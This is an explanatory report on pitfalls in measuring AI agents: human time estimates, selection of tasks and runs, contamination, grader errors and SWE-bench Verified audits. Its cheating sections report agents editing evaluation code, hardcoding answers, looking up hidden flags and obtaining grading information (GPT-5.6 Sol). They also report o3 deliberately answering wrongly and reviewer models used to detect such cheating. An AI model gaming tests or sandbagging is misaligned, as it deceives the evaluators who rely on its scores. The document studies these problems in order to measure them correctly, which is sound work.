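METR's human times come from contractors skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means they lack the background an employee would have. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for an expert in the field, and suggests reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

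METR estimates a task's length from the geometric mean time of successful human attempts only, which can make the task look shorter than it is. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two give up after 10. The geometric mean of the successful times is 6 hours. The two who gave up would have needed more than 10 hours each, so the mean for all five would be at least about 7.4 hours. If this happens mostly on long tasks, agents get too little credit for completing them. METR lists failed human attempts among the things its model doesn't yet account for.

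AI help can also shorten the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different set of tasks, notes that people doing the RE-Bench tasks were allowed to use language models. When people finish faster, the tasks count as shorter, which lowers the agents' horizons. Only five tasks are involved, but the same five moved Opus 4.6's horizon by almost five hours.

If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with an expert's advice. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Where it had both an estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task estimated at eight hours could take two.

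Errors in guessed task lengths don't cancel out among the longest tasks. If ten tasks would each take 8 hours but the guesses range from 2 to 32, the tasks listed as longest are the ones with the most exaggerated guesses, and an agent that completes the one guessed at 32 hours gets credit for 32 hours of work. METR's rough calculation suggests that correcting for this would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

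Some of these choices lengthen the horizon and others shorten it, and nobody knows the net effect. A dataset with human completion times should at least include how many people attempted each task, how many succeeded, and which times are estimates. Readers could then repeat the analysis using only the tasks with measured times.

### When participants choose the tasks

METR's experiments with software developers instead measure how much AI tools change the time people take to finish their own work. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first study.

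The developers described each task before starting it, and random assignment then determined whether they could use AI. They recorded how long each task took.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR regards the data as only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

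Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to join or to continue because the study required them to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

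Random assignment can't fix this selection problem, because it makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks that developers submitted. The missing tasks and people are probably those for which AI saves the most time, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup.

The bias is hard to quantify because the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and nobody knows what share of their work they withheld. Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on submitted tasks and would save 50% on withheld ones. The overall saving would be about 10% if the withheld tasks are a tenth of all the work, and about 24% if they are four tenths. Both shares are invented, and the developers' answers are compatible with either.

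*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, gives some support to METR's view of the direction of the bias. It found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So developers seem to have some idea of where AI will help, which they would need for their withholding of tasks to bias the result. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals. TFD's adjusted figure of 20% assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, so it's best read as an illustration.

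Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI is too short, and AI again looks less useful than it is. Other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. Calling the estimate a "lower bound" is therefore a reasonable judgement about the likely bias but not a mathematical guarantee.

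METR is considering several changes, and most involve a trade-off. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules, but they would cost more per hour. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from withholding any, but the study would be less realistic because they wouldn't be working on their own projects. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who hate working without AI would have even more reason not to take part. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of ordinary AI use and further tests of agents working alone.

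A simpler addition would be to ask developers for one line about each task they withhold, estimating how long it would take with and without AI. This wouldn't reveal the true speedup on those tasks, but it would replace the invented shares above with real ones.

### How well the tasks cover real work

Company data give some idea of how much the tasks in a test can differ from the work people actually do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete tasks that the company's own researchers give them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists these success rates:

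| Type of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software to run trained models | 25% |

These tasks all come from AI research at a single company, and the rates still differ by up to 54 percentage points. A dataset of mostly monitoring tasks would provide very little evidence of the agents' ability to write the software that runs a model.

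A change in the mix of tasks can also look like progress. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But the company warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and software for running models, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve.

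OpenAI's figures are far below what METR's chart would suggest. If GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about 40 hours on METR's suite, an agent of similar ability should easily complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon on internal tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

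Naam attributes part of the gap to selection, because tests that a machine can grade favour clear-cut tasks. That is plausible, but his ratios mix several effects. His METR-based figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured on METR's tasks. The human times also aren't directly comparable, since Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Dividing his ratios by ten would leave only a three- or fourfold gap, which messier tasks could explain. The companies' figures have a selection problem too. If researchers mostly delegate work they expect agents to handle, the success rate across all their work would be even lower.

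METR's November update includes a few tasks that depend on judgement, a kind that automatic grading usually excludes. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR can't say much about how quickly models are improving at these tasks because there are so few of them, but the results suggest that a horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to this kind of work.

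### Correct the mix of tasks where possible

When a dataset has the wrong mix of tasks, an analyst can often correct it by post-stratification. The analyst sorts the records into types, calculates the success rate for each, and averages those rates according to each type's share of the target population:

estimate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

Here each W is a type's share of the target population, and each p is the success rate for that type in the dataset. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of an agent's work and wants to know how well the agent would do across all the company's office tasks.

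| Type of task | Records | Success rate | Share of the company's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 700 | 90% | 20% |
| Analysing data | 250 | 70% | 30% |
| Writing reports | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 0 | unknown | 10% |

The raw success rate is 82.5%, mostly because the dataset is full of bug fixes. Weighting the three task types that have records by their shares of all tasks gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 55 successes per 100 tasks. These types make up 90 of every 100 tasks, so their success rate is 55/90, or about 61%. The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because nearly half of the weight now falls on just 50 reports. If the records are independent, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

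The company needs to know the real shares, which may require a survey of how its staff spend their time. METR's weights reduce the influence of large families of similar tasks, but they don't match the suite to the frequency of tasks in any real job.

Post-stratification also works only if the records of each type are representative of that type. The 50 reports might be the short ones that staff trusted the agent with, in which case 40% would be too high. Reweighting METR's developer data by type of task would fail for the same reason. If a developer submits one bug fix but withholds another because AI would do it ten times faster, the bug fixes in the dataset are not representative of bug fixes in general.

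Weighting can't provide a success rate for supplier negotiations, because there are no records of them to weight. The agent's overall success rate would be 55% if it failed at all of them and 65% if it succeeded at all of them. The company can report that range, limit its claim to the other 90% of tasks, or have the agent attempt some negotiations. Assigning negotiations the average success rate of the other three types would give a single figure of 61%, but would assume that the agent is about as good at bargaining with people as at working with code, data and text.

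## Check for leaked answers, cheating and discarded runs

A dataset of real runs on well-chosen tasks can still give the wrong success rate if the model saw the answers in training, the agent found them during the run, or somebody dropped runs before publishing the rest. Each problem takes different evidence to detect.

| Problem | When it happens | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the training data included the task or its solution | Before the run | Task dates and training cut-offs; scores on new or private tasks |
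| Cheating: the agent looked up the answer or exploited a flaw in the grading | During the run | The full log |
| Discarded runs: somebody left some results out | After the run | The number of runs started and the number reported |

Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others. Keeping tasks secret doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a weak grader, and even a complete log can't show what was in the model's training data.

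### Tasks that were in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers screened for quality. The tasks come from public repositories that many companies use to train their models. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set in February 2026.

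*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists ways besides training data that benchmark information can leak into an agent, including retrieval systems, prompt libraries and repeated development cycles. A developer who adjusts an agent after every benchmark run can end up fitting it to the tasks, even if the model never trained on them.

The easiest check is to compare the date of each task's solution with the model's training cut-off, the date of the newest material in its training data. A model can't have memorised a solution written after its cut-off. Some benchmark developers therefore keep collecting new tasks and test each model only on those from after its cut-off. But new tasks may be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old ones leaked.

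An older model can help separate contamination from a difference in task difficulty. Suppose a model with a cut-off at the end of 2025 solves 80% of tasks from 2024 and 60% of tasks from 2026. A model with a cut-off at the end of 2023 can't have seen either set, and it solves 50% of the 2024 tasks and 45% of the 2026 tasks. Its 5-point drop suggests that the newer tasks are slightly harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by about the same amount, contamination is a likely explanation for the other 15 points of the newer model's drop.

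Evaluators can also keep their tasks private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 coding tasks written by experts, keeps 76 of them private and compares its tasks with 93 public datasets to find close matches. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for mistakes. METR (2025) faced this trade-off with MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent logs for testing software that detects cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR published only the 7,179 logs for tasks that were already public.

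If the tasks are old and public, an evaluator can compare the agent's solutions with the originals. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for tasks based on real changes to public code and found that agents weren't reproducing the original changes word for word. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison can't rule out contamination, because a model may remember how to approach a problem without remembering the exact code.

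*SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 on three SWE-bench benchmarks, and excluded the suspect problems from its headline scores. This removes doubtful successes, but it also changes the mix of tasks, because memorised problems may be easier than the rest. Readers need the scores with and without these problems, and the number of problems excluded.

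### Answers found during the run

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation divides cheating into two types. In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that reveals the solution. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. NIST uses "contamination" here for what happens during a run, while most writers use it for training data, so readers have to check which meaning a source uses.

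In NIST's tests of security agents on Cybench, some agents found the hidden flags or complete walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified, some found newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Such cheating led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs. On Cybench, NIST found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested.

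These shares would hardly change an average score, but they come from 2025 and may not hold for newer models. In an experiment cited by NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Evaluators can prevent many lookups by cutting off internet access, but then the test leaves out a tool that many agents ordinarily have. The software for *SWE Atlas* needed internet access, so its team searched every model's tool calls for lookups instead. Evaluators can also repair the tasks and graders. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), reviewers checked all 731 public tasks of an existing benchmark, discarded 89, repaired 391 and made every grader harder to game.

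Evaluators also disagree about what counts as cheating. METR's definition covers agents that exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies that the task disallows. NIST would count a run as cheating if the agent looked up an answer, even if no instruction forbade it, but METR might not. Two evaluators could therefore report different cheating rates for the same logs.

### How to analyse the logs

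Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read logs because a pass or fail leaves out how the agent got there. A complete log therefore includes more than the agent's instructions, actions and final answer. It also contains the starting state of the environment, the model's reasoning where available, the reason the run stopped, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. They give four principles for analysing it:

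1. **Choose the question first.** Someone looking for deleted databases needs to miss as few as possible, and can check each suspected case by hand. Someone estimating how a behaviour affects success has to worry equally about missed cases and false alarms.
2. **Check that the log contains what the question requires.** Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all the rules it received.
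3. **Write a rubric and test it against human judgement.** A rubric is a written procedure for deciding whether a log shows the behaviour. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads examples, narrows the rubric, and then compares its labels with people's labels on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. **Compare the labels with the outcomes.** If agents looked for leaked answers in 50 of 1,000 runs but failed 45 of them anyway, only five successes are in doubt.

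The cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected show that logs can reveal scores that are too low as well as too high.

| Effect on the score | What people found in the logs |
|---|---|
| Too high | Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers |
| Too high | Agents wrote fixed answers into a program instead of solving the problem |
| Too high | An agent "reproduced" a scientific figure by reading text files instead of running the analysis |
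| Too high | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |
| Too low | Tool errors caused half or more of the failures in several evaluations |
| Too low | A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task suites, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
| Too low | Overly strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research, understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17% |
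| Too low | OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions |

Refusals can also lower a score, as they did when Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), Wynne and Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute report similar refusals, along with faulty tools. Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense when estimating whether a customer would get the job done, but it is misleading when estimating whether the model could carry out an attack.

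Most people use a benchmark to predict success on other tasks, so it matters how an agent passed. An agent that copied a published answer may fail when there is no answer to copy. Ignoring how the agent passed is reasonable if someone only wants to know whether it can pass the test.

A more serious objection is that evaluators can't read every step of thousands of long runs. They use language models to do it, and those models make mistakes too. NIST gives its reviewer models the log, the original score and the intended solution. Each model outputs a confidence rating from 1 to 10, its reasons and the relevant messages. NIST's published results include detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

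METR tested reviewer models of this kind on MALT. The best caught 80% to 90% of the runs with cheating or deliberate underperformance while wrongly flagging 5% of the other runs. Even at that accuracy, most of the flagged runs could be honest when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewer model catches 85% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag 17 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so about a quarter of the flagged runs involve cheating.

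If the error rates are known, an analyst can estimate the true share of cheating runs from the share flagged:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the reviewer model flagged 66 of 1,000 runs, or 6.6%, so the estimate is (0.066 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 2%, which is correct. But if the analyst assumed a false-alarm rate of 4%, the estimate would be 3.2%. When cheating is rare, people should check the flagged runs. METR also warns that many of MALT's examples are obvious, so reviewer models may miss more of the subtle ones.

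### The rule for cheating is part of the estimate

After finding cheating runs, evaluators have to decide how to count them. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about how its work would be graded. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

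| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | — |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same set of runs. The rule also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

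Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It thinks Sol's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

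The rule for counting cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 long tasks, completes 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The agent might have completed any number of the 40 tasks honestly, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The 50% figure is correct only if the agent would have done equally well on the tasks where it cheated. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, the true rate is lower.

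So evaluators should state the rule next to the number, for example "about 11.3 hours, counting detected cheating as failure". They should choose the rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the number they prefer. They should also explain how they detect cheating. If reviewers in the invented example missed 6 of the 40 cheating runs, the strictest rule would give 36% instead of 30%. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should publish that wording where they can.

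### Set limits when outcomes are missing

Anyone with the full set of logs can see cheating runs, but other runs never reach the dataset because a server crashed, a user gave up or somebody deleted the results. Readers should first ask how many runs were started. If that is more than the number reported, the publisher should explain the difference.

Even without an explanation, it's possible to set limits on the success rate, as with the supplier negotiations that had no records. Suppose that 30% of outcomes are missing from an invented dataset, and that 80% of the recorded runs succeeded. The recorded successes make up 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all runs. If every missing run failed, the true rate is 56%. If every missing run succeeded, it is 86%. With m for the missing share and p for the success rate among recorded runs:

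lowest possible rate = (1 − m)p

highest possible rate = (1 − m)p + m

The gap between the limits equals the missing share, so collecting more runs with the same share missing won't narrow it. Reporting 80% assumes that the missing runs would have succeeded as often as the recorded ones. That may be true if the runs were lost to random server failures, but it is unlikely if users stopped the agent because it was doing badly.

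Knowing why outcomes are missing can narrow the range. Suppose a third of the missing runs crashed before the agent's first step because of a fault unrelated to the task. An analyst can reasonably exclude them, which leaves 90% of the total and puts the success rate between 56/90 (about 62%) and 76/90 (about 84%).

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) reports a similar calculation with real data. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who installed a logging tool made by Entire.io. The tool stores each log with the code that the developer commits (saves to the project's history). If a developer gives up on the agent's work and commits nothing, the log never enters the dataset.

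A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated what the average would be if developers had abandoned some share of all sessions and each of those scored zero. It would be 65.9 with 10% abandoned, 58.6 with 20% and 51.2 with 30%. The true share is unknown, so these figures show how sensitive the average is to abandoned sessions but don't correct it.

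### Correct a release that left out failures

People who collect logs to train new agents may keep mostly successful runs so that the new agent copies good work. The share of successes in such a collection therefore depends mainly on what its publisher chose to keep.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 400, a true success rate of 40%. The publisher releases every success but only 100 of the 600 failures, chosen at random. In the release, 400 of 500 runs succeeded, so the success rate appears to be 80%.

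If the publisher discloses how it chose the runs, an analyst can recover the true rate with inverse-probability weighting. This method weights each record by one divided by π, its inclusion probability:

estimate = Σ(Yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and Σ sums over all released records. Each success counts once because it was certain to be included, and each failure counts six times because it had a 1 in 6 chance of being included. The estimate is 400 / (400 + 100 × 6) = 40%.

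The same weights correct other results. Suppose people stepped in during 40 of the 400 released successes and 50 of the 100 released failures. The unweighted share of runs with human help is 90/500, or 18%. The weighted share is (40 + 50 × 6) / 1,000, or 34%. It is higher because the release contains too few failures, and people stepped in more often during failures than successes.

Inverse-probability weighting requires known inclusion probabilities, all above zero. If the publisher had released no failures, weighting could not correct for their absence. If it had disclosed only that it "reduced the number of failures", an analyst would have to guess the fraction kept, and a guess of one in four would give a success rate of 50% instead of 40%. It also matters which failures the publisher kept. If it had picked the 100 most interesting ones, the weighted success rate would still be 40%, but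 the 34% could be far off, since interesting failures may need more human help than others.

### What public collections leave out

Most large public collections of agent work come from GitHub, and their rules for including a run differ. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests written by five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that its maintainers can accept or reject. Runs in which an agent gets stuck before proposing anything don't appear in the dataset, so the share of pull requests that maintainers accept isn't a success rate for all the work people give to agents.

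*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) has a similar gap. It combines 14,789 sessions from chat histories that developers had stored in public repositories with 5,785 from SWE-chat. Both sources include a session only if its log ends up in a public repository, so combining them adds records but doesn't recover the sessions that both leave out.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem. The team collected 635,886 sessions without asking developers to opt in, because GitHub shows the logs of agents that run on its own servers for public projects. They kept sessions regardless of outcome, including those that ended in an error and those whose logs they couldn't find. Their averages imply that about 11,000 sessions, or less than 2%, have an empty log, so any limits based on missing logs would be narrow.

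AgentLogs covers only public repositories with at least 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Nearly all its sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and the model's name is missing for about a quarter of all sessions. A change in record-keeping can also look like a change in use. The number of sessions jumped between 24 November and 8 December 2025, when 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions.

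A new release of a dataset can cover a different mix of developers and tools. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, but the change in mix could also explain part of the rise.

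Researchers who reuse a collection often filter it again. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions (0.97%) into test tasks. Its filters favoured sessions in which the user and the agent went back and forth and the result could be checked automatically. The paper reports both numbers, so readers can see how strict the selection was.

Some filters remove behaviour that a later user might want to measure. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) began with the 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat's first release and kept 716. One of its filters removed sessions that earlier researchers had labelled as showing misaligned behaviour. This suited the study, which needed starting points without known misbehaviour, but the remaining sessions can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

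The researchers also took at most four sessions from any repository, because about 31 of a random 100 sessions would have come from Entire.io's own. The final 100 sessions cover 41 repositories. The cap adds variety, but it gave a session from a small repository a much better chance of selection than one from Entire.io's, so an average over all SWE-chat users would need weights.

METR deliberately looked for misbehaviour when it built MALT. It searched existing logs for unusual scores and suspicious keywords, and it produced another 1,505 runs, mainly by instructing models to misbehave. The dataset contains 103 unprompted examples of agents trying to get around a task's rules, or 0.9% of its logs. METR warns that such shares don't indicate how common the behaviour is.

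### Count the submissions behind a top score

A publisher can also leave out whole sets of runs. A developer might test ten versions of an agent and publish only the best result, which will usually be partly luck.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. Its score on one pass has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the developer makes ten passes and publishes the highest score, the published score will average about 58%, even though every run is real and nobody has cheated on a task.

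The best-documented example involves chatbots rather than agents. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues didn't have those versions' scores, so the size of any advantage to Meta is unknown.

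To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, a gap that can only be chance. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

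Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and stop companies from withdrawing results. Similarly, a developer who publishes an agent's score can report every pass. In the invented example, the ten passes would average close to 50%.

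## Check what counts as success and who decided it

Once it is clear which runs count, the next thing to check is how each one was graded. A grader can accept a failed attempt (a false pass) or reject a successful one (a false fail). False passes raise the measured success rate and false fails lower it, so a dataset can have roughly the right overall rate even though many individual records are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model that checked recommended items against a shop's catalogue made 8 false passes and 16 false fails, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

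Whether a grade is wrong also depends on the claim it is used to support. A patch (a set of changes to a program's code) may fix a bug but be too untidy for the project to accept. Passing it is correct if the claim is that the agent fixes bugs, but not if the claim is that the project can use the agent's code. A dataset therefore needs a written definition of success as well as the name of the grader.

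### Kinds of grader and their usual errors

| Grader | How it decides | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program tests | Run the agent's code and check the results | The tests miss a case that the code gets wrong | The tests demand a detail that the task never mentioned |
| Matching rule | Compares the answer, or the final state of a system, with a stored one | The agent lists every possible answer | The agent words a correct answer differently |
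| Language-model judge | Reads the work and applies a rubric | The judge accepts a plausible but wrong answer | The judge rejects an unusual but correct answer |
| Human reviewer | Reads or tries out the work | The reviewer overlooks a bug | The reviewer rejects sound work as a matter of taste |
| Self-report | The agent or its user says whether the task is done | The agent claims to have finished when it hasn't | The user dislikes the result of a task done as asked |

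Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how large such errors can get. They studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks.

KernelBench asks for fast code for graphics chips and tests each program on random inputs. Only the inputs' values varied, not their shape or layout in memory, so programs that would fail on other layouts could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this gap raised the share of programs graded correct by about 31 percentage points. Some random inputs also fail to expose wrong programs. For example, the function relu turns every negative number into zero, so a test that uses only negative numbers can't distinguish it from a program that always returns zero.

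WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, often checks only whether the reply contains the right answer, so an agent can pass by giving the right answer along with several wrong ones. Its language-model judge also accepted an empty reply on tasks where the expected answer was "N/A". These problems raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

Other graders check the state of the system after the agent finishes. CVE-Bench is a benchmark of attacks on web applications, and its grader searched a database log for the command SLEEP as evidence of one type of attack. But the command can appear in the log even if the database never executed it, and this raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, underestimated one agent's performance because its graders relied on the layout of live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped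 working, which made the agent's score on those 46 tasks 28 points too low.

People grade better than fixed rules when the work calls for judgement, but how evaluators ask for a grade can influence the grade people give. In the catalogue study, the grading form showed the language model's verdict on each item. The paper acknowledges that this biases people towards agreeing with the model, so the model's measured accuracy may be too high. Evaluators can avoid this by having people submit their grades before they see any other verdict.

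Self-reports are the easiest grades to collect and the least reliable. An agent that has misunderstood a task may mistakenly report success, and a user who hasn't run the code may believe it. If a dataset has only self-reports, its "success rate" is the share of runs in which someone claimed success. Independently checking a random sample of those claims would show how far the claimed success rate is from the actual one.

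### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are a good case to study because experts screened them carefully and later audits still found many faults. The reported bugs come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests, which come in two sets:

- Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it check whether the agent solved the problem.
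- Tests that passed both before and after the original fix check whether the agent broke anything else.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

The programmers who wrote the tests meant them to check one particular fix, not to grade agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report says that the library ignores a certain option. To pass, an agent has to make the library issue a warning with the exact wording the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

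OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to find such problems in 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the description was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale or flagged another major problem. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

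A rule that lets any one of three reviewers remove a task also discards good tasks. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of good tasks, independently of the others, the rule would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted this in return for more confidence in the tasks it kept. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI selected 500 by including as many of the hardest as possible and choosing the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour.

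GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. A higher share of easy tasks could have caused some of the increase, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty. Success rates also rose within difficulty levels, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than just hard ones.

The screening was much less thorough about false passes. The developers rated whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were easy to game only in a free-text box. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch, and that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

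### What the 2026 audits found

OpenAI audited the benchmark again before it stopped reporting scores on it, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and selected 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

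| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% |
| Total with serious problems | 59.4% |

In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The original programmer chose that name, but it isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of the three bugs fixed by the original change, but the tests check all three.

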